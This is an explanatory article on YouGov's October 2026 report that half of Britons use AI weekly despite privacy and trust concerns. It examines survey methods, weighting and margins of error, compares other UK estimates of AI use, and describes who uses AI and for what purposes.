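# YouGov's October 2026 survey of Britons: worried about AI, yet half use it every week

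## What did YouGov report, and how is such a survey made?

In October 2026 the polling company YouGov published an article about how people in Britain use artificial intelligence (AI) and how they feel about it. AI is a loose term for software that does things people once thought required human intelligence, such as answering questions, recognising faces or translating a letter. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most public talk of AI has been about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or sound on request. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are other examples. Pollsters in Britain often ask about AI, and they tend to find that both use and worry are common.

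YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that Britons have concerns about AI, but half of them still use it every week. According to the summary, the concerns centre on privacy and trust and do "not appear to be stopping regular use". This account is based on the headline and summary, which do not give exact percentages, question wording, fieldwork dates or sample size.

"Half of Britons" seems to mean half of all adults, including those who never use AI. "Every week" most likely means at least once a week by the respondent's own account, which covers both someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week and a programmer who works with one all day. The hedge "appear" is worth keeping because high worry and high use across the country don't show whether the worried people are the ones using AI.

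How far readers can rely on the figure of "half" depends on how YouGov generalises from a sample, usually of one or two thousand people, to more than 50 million adults.

### The panel and the questionnaire

YouGov began running online surveys in the UK in 2000, expanded to the United States in 2006 and now works in more than 50 countries, according to YouGov's *Methodology*. Much of its work is for paying clients, but its editorial staff also run surveys for publication. All of this work draws on a panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires.

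Any adult can join YouGov's panel. YouGov finds new members through advertising, search engines, social media and partner websites, and gives them points that they can eventually exchange for a small sum of money or the equivalent. According to YouGov's *How we ensure our samples reflect the real world*, the company checks each newcomer for a working email address, a device fingerprint, a location and, if the account looks risky, a government identity document. It also records new members' age, sex, education and other details, and adds to them over the years. Statisticians call this an opt-in or nonprobability panel because people decide for themselves to sign up, whereas pollsters recruit a random-sample panel from addresses they have drawn at random.

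Panel members cannot choose which surveys they take, because YouGov's surveys are open only to people it invites. YouGov first decides whose opinion it wants to estimate, looks up the make-up of that population in official statistics, and then invites panel members who match it as a group. If more members fit than it needs, it chooses among them partly by how recently they took a survey, how recently they took one on a similar subject, and how reliably they respond. Its software sends each person who accepts to a questionnaire for which YouGov needs respondents like them.

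This protects a survey about AI from enthusiasts seeking out the questionnaire and campaigners sharing the link on a forum. It does not correct for bias in the panel as a whole. People who fill in online questionnaires for points are presumably comfortable online, and they may be more willing than other people to try a chatbot. YouGov responds to the general concern about online samples by saying that internet access is now so widespread that the views of people with and without it are mostly indistinguishable, and it cites independent academic evidence for this. That argument is stronger for opinions about AI than for AI use, since people without an internet connection can hardly use ChatGPT every week.

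Most YouGov questionnaires take less than 20 minutes, and most surveys stay open for one to five days. YouGov often shuffles the order of questions and answers so that no option benefits from always coming first. It removes respondents who finish implausibly fast, contradict themselves or give the same answer to every item in a list.

A figure for weekly AI use often combines several survey answers, so it depends on how the question was worded. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of American adults, YouGov asked working people and students how often they used AI tools "for work or study". In reply, 8% said they used them many times each day, 11% said one or two times daily, and 10% said several times a week. The next option was once or twice a week, followed by less frequent use. Weekly use is the sum of those four options, and the first three alone make 29%. In December 2025 YouGov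 instead reported on British adults who had used AI "frequently" or "occasionally" over the past year. Those answers can't be converted into a weekly figure, because someone who uses AI every Friday may answer "occasionally".

A percentage also needs a base, the group of people it is a percentage of, and this is easy to overlook. *AI skills for life and work*, a survey of the public on the British government's website, reports that 28% of "the public" feel confident using AI tools in daily life, but the base is the 1,155 respondents who had heard of AI. This excludes people who had never heard of it, few of whom would have called themselves confident.

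### What respondents take "AI" to mean

People think of different things when a survey asks about "AI" without explaining the term. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked US adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or large language models, the technology inside chatbots. Only 3% thought first of search engines and 2% of virtual assistants, which answer spoken requests. Yet many people encounter AI in search engines without looking for it. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reported that about half of US adults use AI chatbots, while 60% read AI Overviews, the machine-written answers that Google places above its search results.

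Those two American figures are 11 points apart, and either could be described as the share of people who "use AI". Someone who reads a Google summary every morning but has never opened a chatbot could honestly answer "every day" or "never" if asked only how often they use AI.

Pollsters deal with this in several ways. Some define the term. Before its questions on AI in June 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics, in ONS (2026), described it to respondents as technology that learns to do tasks by processing large amounts of data such as text and images. That is broad enough to include the word suggestions on a phone keyboard or the recommendations on a film service. Others name products. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* refers to tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Grok, all of them chatbots. Most people recognise such tools, with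 90% of Verian's respondents having heard of them, including 77% of those aged 65 and over. But respondents who are given product names may leave out AI that is built into something else. YouGov has also narrowed the term on occasion. In a July 2026 survey about health information, YouGov (2026) asked about "standalone AI tools", which steers respondents away from counting the answers inside a search engine.

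"Half use AI every week" could describe a count of people who open a chatbot or one that also includes people who use search summaries and voice assistants. The second count should be higher, perhaps by a lot.

### Weighting and rounding

The sample of people who answer never quite matches the population. Young men, say, ignore more invitations than older women do. Weighting corrects for this by counting some answers more and others less. In the simplest case, a respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

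For example, YouGov (2026) interviewed 2,051 adults in Great Britain about social media on 11 and 12 June 2026. The tables it published with the survey give the number of people in each group before and after weighting.

| Group | People interviewed | Count after weighting | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 874 | 991 | 1.13 |
| Women | 1,177 | 1,060 | 0.90 |
| Aged 18–24 | 171 | 215 | 1.26 |
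| Aged 25–49 | 742 | 845 | 1.14 |
| Aged 50–64 | 594 | 507 | 0.85 |
| Aged 65 and over | 544 | 484 | 0.89 |

Too few young adults had answered, so YouGov counted each of them as about one and a quarter people. This weighting often has only a small effect on a headline figure. In the same survey, 57% of 18- to 24-year-olds supported a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, compared with 85% of people aged 65 and over. The published total was 79%, and it would have been just under 80% without the age weighting. Younger people use AI more, so giving them extra weight raises the total for AI use.

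In the UK, YouGov weights by age, gender, social class, region and education. The Reuters Institute's *YouGov research methods* (2021) also lists past votes and, sometimes, interest in politics. It gives the sources of the target figures as the census, official population estimates, election results and large random-sample surveys such as the Labour Force Survey. Weighting the opt-in panel therefore relies partly on random samples that other organisations have paid for.

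None of these traits measures how much a person uses the internet or how curious they are about new technology. Suppose that 60-year-old women with degrees who join online panels are keener on chatbots than those who don't join. Weighting will give the panel the right number of such women but won't correct for their greater keenness. YouGov warns in its account of its methods that weighting cannot account for characteristics left out of the weights.

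YouGov must also decide which population the weighted sample should match. Great Britain means England, Scotland and Wales, and the United Kingdom adds Northern Ireland. The June tables cover Great Britain, as do the regular voting polls, in which YouGov projects the answers of 2,000 people onto the whole population. The July 2026 survey on health information covered 2,100 adults across the UK. YouGov used "Britons" for samples of UK adults in December 2025, so the word in a headline doesn't show which population a survey covers. The choice makes little difference to a figure like weekly AI use. Northern Ireland has about 3% of the UK's people, so even if weekly use there were 20 points lower than in Great Britain, the UK figure would be only 0.6 points lower.

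Rounding comes last, and it can make a total differ from the sum of its parts. In the December 2025 survey, 29% of British adults were very concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity and 45% were somewhat concerned, yet YouGov gave the total as 75%. Rounding could explain the difference, since 29.4% and 45.3%, for example, add up to 74.7%, which rounds to 75%. An editor might reasonably round again in a headline, writing "half" for anything from 48% to 52%.

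### The margin of error

Suppose that exactly half of all adults use AI every week and that a pollster questions 2,000 of them, drawn at random. Luck alone will put a few more or a few less than 1,000 weekly users in the sample. The typical size of that accident, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true proportion and n is the number of people in the sample. With p = 0.5 and n = 2,000 this is √(0.25/2000), or about 1.1 percentage points. About 95 random samples in 100 land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the margin of error is

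1.96 × √(0.25/2000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

A result of 50% then represents a range from about 47.8% to 52.2%. For a sample of 1,000, the same formula gives a margin of 3.1 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it requires interviewing four times as many people. The margin is widest for a result of 50%. In a sample of 2,000, a result of 10% has a margin of 1.3 points.

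YouGov's rule of thumb for the margin of error is roughly ±4 points for 1,000 people and ±2 to 2.5 points for 2,000. The figure for 1,000 is more cautious than the one the textbook formula gives. By that rule, a finding of 50% from 1,000 respondents would be consistent with a true figure between 46% and 54%, so the data would not support a claim that most Britons use AI weekly, or that most do not.

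The margin of error is much larger for smaller groups. The June sample contained 171 people aged 18 to 24, for whom the formula gives a margin of 7.5 points. For 100 people, the margin is close to 10 points, and YouGov tells readers in a footnote to its tables not to use percentages based on fewer than 100 respondents. In a single survey of 2,000, differences in AI use between, say, young Welsh women and young Scottish men would mostly reflect chance.

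The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample, but YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel. The margin therefore describes how much results would vary by chance if the invited and weighted sample behaved like a random one. YouGov says that the margin covers only this kind of variation, and that error can also come from how questions are worded, from some groups being more willing to take surveys, and from respondents wanting to look good.

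Weighting increases the margin of error. If one respondent counted as 500 people, the result would depend heavily on that person's answers, however many others took part. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted random interviews that would give the same precision as the weighted sample. A common approximation, from the statistician Leslie Kish, divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Weighting by age alone, using the groups in the June tables, reduces 2,051 interviews to an effective sample of about 2,007 and raises the margin from 2.16 to 2.19 points. The full set of weights will raise it further, but a plain national sample that starts out close to the population needs little correction.

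Weighting reduced precision far more in the *UK Compass*, a survey of British attitudes to AI by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights. YouGov collected the data between 27 November and 19 December 2025. For its 2,911 respondents, the simple formula gives a margin of error of 1.8 points, but the stated margin after weighting is 2.7.

The researchers recruited extra people from groups they wanted to report on: 250 Black adults, 250 Asian adults and 400 voters in marginal constituencies, where fewer than 3 percentage points had separated the top two parties at the 2024 general election. Pollsters call these oversamples. The researchers then weighted the whole sample by gender, age, region, ethnicity and education, using a procedure called raking. Raking adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait at a time, and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them.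 The 137 respondents who had preferred not to give their ethnicity or education got a weight of zero, which removed them from the results and left 2,774 people.

Those 137 people account for almost none of the gap, since the formula gives a margin of 1.9 points for a sample of 2,774. About 1,320 random interviews would give the 2.7-point margin, so the uneven weights cut the survey's effective size by more than half. The oversamples of ethnic minorities can hardly explain all of that loss. If 200 of 1,000 respondents came from a group that makes up 4% of the population, each of the 200 would get a weight of 0.2 and everyone else a weight of 1.2. Kish's formula would then give an effective sample of 862, a loss of 14%. The rest of the Compass's loss presumably comes from large corrections on other traits, such as education or age, but the methodology does not break it down.

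The 400 extra voters in marginal seats are a separate problem, because they probably count for somewhat more in the Compass's national percentages than they do in the country. The published list of weighting traits does not include how close the contest was in a respondent's constituency, and the researchers did not weight by past vote either. Going by that description, weighting reduced these voters' share only where their region, age or education happened to have that effect. The ±2.7-point margin does not account for any resulting overrepresentation.

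## How many people in Britain use AI every week?

YouGov's finding that half of Britons use AI every week is plausible for autumn 2026, though other surveys are consistent with anything from 45% to 60%. Published estimates of AI use vary far more. Surveys from the last four months of 2025 alone gave results from 24% to 93%, mostly because pollsters asked about different tools and periods, and partly because they reached different kinds of people.

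The largest survey, by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), found that 59% of people aged 16 and over had used generative AI in the previous three months. In December 2025, Verian reported that 69% of adults used AI tools. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) breaks its results down by frequency of use.

Ipsos, another polling company, got lower figures in a study for the BBC. It found that 58% of the public had used a large language model and 35% used one at least weekly (reported in Enock and Margetts, 2026, *Large Language Models in the UK*). Enock and Margetts, of the Oxford Internet Institute, also ran their own survey, in which 92.7% of respondents had used a chatbot. Of those who had, 73.4% used one at least once a week, which is 68% of all respondents.

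The lowest figure came from a narrower question. *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, a survey by the consumer organisation Which?, found that 51% of UK adults used AI tools to search for information in their personal lives, but only 24% did so daily or a few times a week.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) is based on a survey of people in six countries, including the UK, about their use of AI in the last week. The US figure was 36%, and only Argentina's was higher, so the UK's was at most 36%.

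| Pollster | Fieldwork | Sample | Subject of the question | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | June–July 2025 | About 2,000 people in the UK, opt-in | 13 named generative AI tools | Last week | UK no higher than 36% |
| Which? | 10–14 September 2025 | 4,189 UK adults, online | Generative AI tools for searching, in personal life | Usual habit | 51% use them; 24% at least a few times a week |
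| YouGov | 4 December 2025 | 1,287 UK adults, opt-in | AI tools | Past 12 months | 34% frequently; 25% occasionally; 37% not at all |
| Verian | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,427 adults in Great Britain, random-sample panel | AI tools, with five products named | Usual habit | 69% use them; 43% at least a few times a week; 21% at least daily |
| Enock and Margetts | December 2025 | 2,002 UK adults, opt-in | AI chatbots, with a description and examples | Ever; usual habit | 93% ever; 68% at least weekly |
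| DSIT | November 2025–March 2026 | 30,698 people aged 16+ in the UK, random addresses | Generative AI | Last three months | 59% |
| Ipsos for the BBC | Published February 2026 | UK public | Large language models | Ever; usual habit | 58% ever; 35% at least weekly |

### What counts as using AI

In the government's *AI skills for life and work* survey, 75% of people who had heard of AI expected to use predictive text, the word suggestions on a phone, at least once a month over the following year. Fewer expected to use virtual assistants (62%), online recommendations (60%) or generative AI chatbots (38%) that often. A pollster could truthfully report that three-quarters of these people expected to use AI every month, or that fewer than four in ten did, depending on which software counted as AI.

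*UK embraces AI at scale* (2026), by the accounting firm EY, reported that 74% of 1,000 UK consumers had recently used AI. A broad definition probably explains the high figure. EY's examples of AI in daily life include navigation and customer support, so a driver who followed a route on a phone may well have counted. *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom, gives a lower figure because it counts only people who use tools such as ChatGPT to follow the news.

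Purpose also explains much of the gap between Which? and Verian, which put the share of people using AI at least a few times a week at 24% and 43% respectively. Verian asked about use of any kind, but Which? asked only about searching in people's personal lives. This leaves out an office worker who drafts emails with Copilot all day. The three months between the surveys can account for perhaps 4 points of the gap, if use in Britain was growing about as fast as in the Reuters Institute's surveys.

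AI-written search answers are the most important borderline case because so many people see them. In the summer of 2025, 64% of the Reuters Institute's UK respondents said they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the last week, while no more than 36% had used a standalone tool such as ChatGPT. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, one of the researchers, distinguishes intentional use from incidental exposure, in which people come across AI-generated content in services they already use. In *Politicians are increasingly intense use of genAI*, he describes incidental exposure as even more widespread.

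If YouGov's respondents had counted every AI answer they read in search results, the October figure would probably have been well above half. It therefore seems closer to a measure of intentional use, whatever the exact wording was. But intentional use is hard to separate from use by default. Which? found that 27% of people who searched with Gemini, and 26% of those who searched with Meta AI, started using the tool because it was the default option in an app they were using.

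### From "ever" to "every week"

The share of people counted as AI users falls quickly as the required frequency rises. When Verian asked people how often they used AI tools, 66% said they used them at all, 61% at least once a month, 43% at least a few times a week and 21% at least once a day. The published total of 69% comes from a separate question about what people used AI for, and it appears to include the 1% who preferred not to answer.

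Verian did not offer "once a week" as an answer, so people who used AI once a week had to choose between "a few times a week" and "a few times a month". In December 2025, 15% of respondents picked "a few times a month". Weekly use could therefore have been anywhere from 43%, if none of them used AI every week, to 58%, if all of them did.

Enock and Margetts did offer "about once a week" as an answer, so their results give a rough way to divide the 15%. Of their chatbot users, 14.8% chose that answer and 12.8% chose the next one down, roughly monthly use. If Verian's 15% split in the same proportion, about 8 points of it would be weekly users, bringing the total to 51%. Enock and Margetts's respondents were unusually keen on chatbots, so the true total was probably a little lower.

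If DSIT's estimate is right, weekly use last winter was at most 59%, because anyone who uses generative AI every week has also used it in the last three months.

Ipsos's 35% is harder to reconcile with the other figures. It is 8 points below Verian's, even though Verian's figure leaves out many people who use AI exactly once a week. Ipsos also found fewer people who had ever used AI, 58% against Verian's 66% or more, so differences in how the surveys measured frequency don't fully explain the gap. Ipsos may have asked about a narrower set of tools. For example, someone who thinks of Copilot as part of Microsoft Word may not report using a large language model. Earlier fieldwork or a less enthusiastic sample would also lower the Ipsos figures. Enock and Margetts give neither the wording nor the sample size, so the Ipsos result can't be dismissed.

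Verian may have found more users than YouGov did in the same month partly because it listed products and purposes, which jogs people's memories. In YouGov's survey, frequent and occasional users together came to 59%. Verian told respondents that ChatGPT was the best-known AI tool, named four others and then offered thirteen purposes to choose from. A person who would say no to "Do you use AI?" may see "writing letters, emails, or other short messages" and remember using ChatGPT to write a complaint to the council in March.

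The Reuters Institute warns that respondents can misremember their own behaviour. People often remember something as more recent than it was, an error survey researchers call telescoping, and this inflates the figures for "the last week". Asking about usual habits avoids that error, but respondents then have to average over busy and quiet weeks, and few keep track of how often they do something.

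The age range makes little difference. DSIT included 16- and 17-year-olds, who make up about 3% of people aged 16 and over. Even if all of them used generative AI, leaving them out would lower DSIT's 59% only to about 58%.

### Opt-in and random-sample panels

Opt-in panels miss most people who are rarely online, but this now inflates estimates of AI use only slightly. According to DSIT, 95% of adults had used the internet in the last three months. If half of those people use AI every week and none of the remaining 5% do, weekly use in the whole population is 47.5%, and a survey that reached only internet users would be 2.5 points too high.

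The bigger danger is that internet users who join panels differ from those who don't. Enock and Margetts found their respondents through Prolific, where people sign up voluntarily and take studies on a first-come, first-served basis. The sample matched the UK on age, gender and region, but 59% had a degree. In the population targets that Verian used, graduates aged 18 to 69 make up 32% of adults and everyone aged 70 or over makes up another 17%, so even if everyone in the older group had a degree, graduates would be only about half of adults. Enock and Margetts also report that 89% of their respondents rated their own digital skills as good or very good, and they warn that their overall rates of use are unlikely to represent the UK.

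YouGov's selection and weighting should remove part of this bias, and its December 2025 results do not look inflated. Its total of 59% for the past 12 months matches DSIT's three-month figure from randomly drawn addresses, although the longer period should have produced a higher one. It is also below the total from Verian's random-sample panel. The surveys used different wording, so a question that counted fewer people as users could be masking some bias in YouGov's panel. But these comparisons do not suggest an overstatement as large as the Prolific sample's.

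A random-sample panel is designed to prevent the problem during recruitment. For its panel, Public Voice, Verian recruits only people living at addresses sampled from the Royal Mail's master database, a method it acknowledges is relatively expensive.

DSIT wrote to 83,694 randomly chosen addresses rather than using a panel. It gave each address login details for up to four people and sent at least two reminders wherever someone had not yet answered. Some reminders included paper questionnaires, mainly those sent to the most deprived areas and to addresses where DSIT expected every resident to be 65 or over. Of the 32,175 people who completed the survey, 3,600 did so on paper, including some whom an online poll would have had trouble reaching.

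Even a random sample can be skewed by who chooses to answer. The department estimates that 21% of adults at the sampled addresses took part. Verian's December poll was online only and open for three days, and 24% of the panel members invited completed it. People who had not voted in the 2024 general election made up 27% of those who answered but 46% of the population, so Verian counted each of them as about 1.7 people. If non-voters who answer online polls are more comfortable with technology than other non-voters, the weighted estimate of AI use will still be too high.

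### Answers written by software

Some completed questionnaires may come from computer programs. A program built on a large language model can read the questions and pick plausible answers, and its owner can collect the reward. Panels that anyone can join are more vulnerable to this than random-sample panels, which is one reason YouGov checks new members.

Neither kind of panel can easily stop a genuine member from using a chatbot to answer the questionnaire. In December 2025, 3% of adults told Verian that they used AI tools for "filling in forms or questionnaires", although that would also include job applications and council forms.

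The effect of fake responses on a figure for weekly use depends on which answers the programs give. Suppose 5% of a survey's responses are fake and all of those report weekly use. A published result of 50% would then mean that 47.4% of the real people reported weekly use. If the fake responses were evenly split between weekly and less frequent use, they would not change a result of 50%. A real panel member who regularly lets a chatbot answer surveys is a regular user of AI, so the chatbot's answer to this particular question may well be correct.

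### How fast weekly use is growing

Most of the detailed British figures date from the winter of 2025–26, months before YouGov's article. The Reuters Institute's surveys are the best guide to what has happened since, because its researchers ask the same question each year. The Institute found that average weekly use across the six countries rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that it had reached 51% by 2026.

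The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* covers the UK and eight other countries. A summary of weekly use by Felix Simon, one of its co-authors, gives a separate figure for the United States, 49%, but not for Britain. The British share was at most 36% in 2025. It would have been at most 49% in 2026 if it rose by 13 points, as in the United States, or at most 53% if it rose by 17, as in the six-country average.

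That is close to YouGov's half. But YouGov carried out the institute's fieldwork in 2025, using opt-in samples. If it did so again in 2026, any bias in its panel would affect both results, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

Growth in Britain may also have been slower than in the other countries. Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults in May and June 2025 for the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, and more than half had already used generative AI tools. The following winter, DSIT found that 59% had done so in the last three months, so the number of users does not seem to have jumped in between. Another large rise in weekly use would have to come partly from occasional users using AI more often. Some people are trying to use it less, and according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, the popularity of AI is starting to wane. They may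 still use a chatbot every week, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the growth of 2025 continued.

### A range for late 2026

Weekly use last winter was probably between Ipsos's 35% and the 51% estimated from Verian's tables. Growth of 13 to 17 points a year would add about 11 to 14 points in the ten months to October 2026. Adding the slower growth to Ipsos's figure gives 46%, and adding the faster growth to the Verian estimate gives 65%.

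The upper end is less likely than the lower end. Verian prompted its respondents generously and reached them only online, and the 51% estimate takes its split from a sample of chatbot enthusiasts. YouGov also found half, using a kind of panel that is more likely to overstate AI use than understate it. At the lower end, growth in Britain may have been a little slower than in the United States.

In October 2026, the share of British adults who choose to use a chatbot or similar tool at least once a week is therefore probably between 45% and 60%, and most likely half or slightly more. This range is a judgement based on conflicting surveys, not a margin of error. Ipsos's 35% would still be right only if weekly use in Britain had not changed since last winter. Including people who only read AI-written answers above their search results would probably take the total past 60%.

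## Who uses AI, and for what?

Weekly AI users are younger than Britons as a whole, and more likely to be male and to have a degree. Most use it for everyday tasks such as looking something up or drafting an email, while a minority also discuss their health, relationships or a difficult decision with it.

### Age

According to Verian's December 2025 tables, people aged 25 to 44 make up about a third of British adults but nearly half of those who use AI at least a few times a week. People aged 65 and over make up 23% of adults but only 9% of these frequent users. The table below shows Verian's results as percentages of everyone in each age group, including people who never use AI.

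| Age | At least daily | At least a few times a week | Never | Use it for work | Use it for study | Use it for personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 20% | 58% | 11% | 21% | 55% | 64% |
| 25–34 | 35% | 64% | 14% | 54% | 32% | 76% |
| 35–44 | 29% | 56% | 19% | 47% | 22% | 70% |
| 45–54 | 24% | 45% | 32% | 33% | 14% | 62% |
| 55–64 | 18% | 35% | 39% | 23% | 11% | 56% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 17% | 65% | 4% | 4% | 33% |

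In YouGov's survey from the same month, 58% of 18- to 24-year-olds said they used AI frequently, compared with 30% of people aged 45 to 54 and 19% of those aged 55 and over. The figure for the youngest adults matches Verian's for use at least a few times a week, but the figures for older people are lower. YouGov's vaguer wording may explain some of the difference.

Daily use is highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 15 points above the 20% for those aged 18 to 24. Verian interviewed only 103 people in the younger group, which gives their figure a margin of error of about 8 points, but the gap is still unlikely to be chance. Work is the obvious explanation, as people aged 25 to 34 are far more likely to use AI in a job. But the gap can't be due to students using AI less than workers do. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports that 56%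 of university students used AI for their studies at least a few times a week in April 2026, while 33% of workers used it that often for their jobs. The young adults who rarely use AI may be mostly those who are neither at university nor in an office.

Use drops steeply among older people. DSIT found that at least 75% of people in every age group under 45 had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 18% of those aged 75 to 84 and 8% of those aged 85 and over. Lack of internet access explains little of this. In the same survey, 78% of people aged 75 to 84 had been online in the previous three months, but only about 23% of those internet users had used generative AI. Retirement doesn't fully explain the drop either, because personal use also falls, from 56% of Verian's respondents aged 55 to 64 to 33% of those aged 65 and over.

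### Sex, education and region

Among Verian's respondents, 49% of men and 38% of women used AI at least a few times a week, and 25% of men and 18% of women used it every day. Men were three times as likely as women to use it to write computer code, but only 9% of men did, too few to explain much of the gap. More men than women also used it for everyday purposes, such as finding information (61% against 49%). Similar shares of men (13%) and women (12%) used it for help with health, fitness or mental health.

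Differences by education are larger. Three-quarters of people with a degree had used generative AI in the three months before they answered DSIT's survey, compared with 48% of people with other qualifications and 19% of those with none. Age explains some of this gap, because older people are more likely to have left school without qualifications. But graduates also tend to have jobs better suited to AI. In the survey by the Policy Institute at King's College London, 49% of graduate workers thought AI could do at least some of their daily work as well as they could, compared with 33% of other workers.

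The share of people who had used generative AI ranged from 51% in North East England to 69% in London, according to DSIT. London has a young population with many graduates, which may explain part of the 18-point gap.

Income probably matters too, since AI is most common in some well-paid industries. According to YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*, 66% of British workers in IT and telecoms and 57% of those in financial services used AI in their jobs in March 2026, compared with 32% of all workers.

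### At work

In YouGov's survey, 32% of workers used AI in their jobs. Of these, 60% used it for "very little" of their work, 34% for some of it and only 6%, or about 2% of all workers, for most or all of it. Yet 35% of those who used AI at work did so daily and another 43% at least once a week, so about a quarter of all British workers used AI in their jobs every week.

These are the main tasks for which they used it:

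| Task | Share of workers who use AI in their job |
|---|---|
| Summarising information | 60% |
| Editing or checking their own text | 56% |
| Asking questions or doing research | 56% |
| Coming up with ideas | 48% |
| Writing letters or emails | 46% |
| Writing text for internal documents | 45% |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 44% |
| Collating data | 37% |
| Analysing data | 36% |

In an April survey by the Policy Institute at King's College London, 837 of 1,215 workers (69%) used AI for work, more than twice YouGov's share. But its question mentioned Google's AI search mode and AI features built into other software, and the 69% includes people who use AI only rarely. The two surveys' results are much closer for summarising information. The most common task in the King's survey was gathering and summarising information from the internet, which only 29% of the AI users did. That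 is about 20% of all workers, almost the same as the 19% who used AI to summarise information in YouGov's survey.

Only 25% of people who use AI at work told YouGov that they used tools their organisation required, while 71% used tools that their employer neither required nor prohibited, and 11% used tools that their employer had banned or would frown upon. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some people use several tools. Many employers seem to have no AI policy. When the Policy Institute at King's College London asked all workers whether their employer encouraged or discouraged AI use, 42% said it had given no clear guidance, 25% said it encouraged them and 17% said it discouraged them.

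### Which tools people use

Microsoft's Copilot is the most common AI tool in British workplaces. Among workers who use AI in their jobs, 58% use Copilot, 48% use ChatGPT and 17% use Gemini, according to YouGov. No other tool reached 10%. Copilot has an advantage because Microsoft builds it into the office software that many employers already buy.

Outside work, ChatGPT is by far the most widely used AI tool. In September 2025, Which? found that 47% of UK adults had used it at least once to search for information, compared with 22% for Gemini, 21% for Copilot and 18% for Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp and Instagram.

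More recent figures measure preference rather than use. In daily surveys, YouGov asks people which AI tools they would consider using and then which of those they like best. Turner's *Which AI Brands Are Winning Over UK Users?* reported that 30% of UK AI users preferred ChatGPT, followed by Amazon's voice assistant Alexa (12.7%), Copilot (11.6%), Gemini (11.3%) and Anthropic's Claude (4.3%). ChatGPT's lead shrank during 2026, from 35.8% in March to 30.7% in July, while Gemini rose from 7% to 11.4%.

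Preferences also differ by occupation. Among office workers who deal mainly with information, 15.9% preferred Copilot and 6.4% Alexa. Among frontline workers, such as those in shops or on hospital wards, 8.6% preferred Copilot and 14.4% Alexa. The ranking counts Alexa as an AI tool, but DSIT does not count voice assistants as generative AI.

### Looking things up

Personal use is more common than use at work. Of the generative AI users who answered DSIT's questionnaire online, 83% had used it for personal reasons, 54% for work and 27% for education. Finding information is the most common purpose. In December 2025, 55% of all adults told Verian they used AI to find something out or research a topic, while 29% used it to write letters, emails or other short messages and 21% to make pictures or videos.

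In YouGov's 2026 report on online search, 67% of people in Great Britain who search for information online still started with a search engine when they had a specific question, and 21% started with AI. These figures come from a summary of the report by the marketing firm STM Agency, *What YouGov’s Search and AI Report Tells Us About Online Discovery* (2026). Over the previous 30 days, 85% of online searchers had used a search engine and 31% had used an AI assistant. AI assistant use was 42% among Millennials, who were born between about 1981 and 1996, and 35% among the younger Generation Z.

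The same report also gives a much higher figure for AI search. According to Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines*, 58% of online searchers sometimes begin a query with an AI assistant, though only 18% do so daily. Some of the 58% must do so less than once a month, or they would have been among the 31%. People may also forget these searches when a pollster asks them to pick from a list of places where they have looked for information.

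Among people who search with AI, 54% said they use an assistant to get a direct answer, the most common reason STM Agency lists. Other reasons were summarising information (34%), checking something found elsewhere (28%), comparing options (25%) and solving a technical or practical problem (24%). Many of these searches are probably similar to what people used to type into Google, and reveal about as much about the user.

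### Health

In July 2026, YouGov found that 8% of UK adults turned first to a standalone AI tool for health information, the same share as turned first to friends or family. Another 26% started with a search engine, 23% with a health website such as the NHS's and 17% with a healthcare professional. Millennials were again the most likely to choose AI, at 13%, compared with 10% of Generation Z and 3% of Baby Boomers, who were born in the two decades after the Second World War.

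More people use AI for health at some point than turn to it first. YouGov reported that 16% had used it in the last three months to research a condition, 16% to understand symptoms and 9% to decide whether they needed professional advice. These are probably percentages of all adults, although YouGov describes them as percentages of adults who had used AI for a health purpose. If that description were right, even the most common purposes would apply to only about one in six people who had used AI for health. Percentages of all adults would also be more consistent with Verian's finding that 12% of adults used AI for help with health, fitness or mental health.

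Older people use AI for health less often mainly because fewer of them use AI at all. Only 7% of Verian's respondents aged 65 and over used it for health, compared with 22% of those aged 18 to 24. Among people who used AI for anything, the figures were about 19% and 25%. The difference between old and young users was much larger for writing letters and emails, which about 16% of older users and 43% of young users did with AI. The sample included too few older users for these figures to be precise, but they suggest that older people who use AI are only somewhat less likely than young users to use it for health.

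### Personal problems

Among people who used a chatbot at least once a week, 31% used one for personal and emotional support at least occasionally (12% very often and 19% occasionally), according to Enock and Margetts. Another 24% did so very rarely, and 45% never did. A quarter of weekly users had deep or meaningful conversations with a chatbot at least occasionally, and 14% used one for role-play, such as chatting with an invented character.

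These percentages leave out everyone who uses chatbots less than weekly, and the sample had an unusually high share of graduates and confident internet users. The category was also broad. Its examples were talking through relationship problems and asking for help with important decisions, so it could include both someone in despair and someone choosing between two job offers.

DSIT asked a narrower question and got a much lower figure. It found that 10% of generative AI users had used it for support with emotional or relationship issues in the last three months. Even if all of them were weekly users, they would be only 13% of weekly users. The true share who confide in a chatbot about their feelings is probably closer to DSIT's figure, because DSIT sampled random addresses and its question did not mention decisions.

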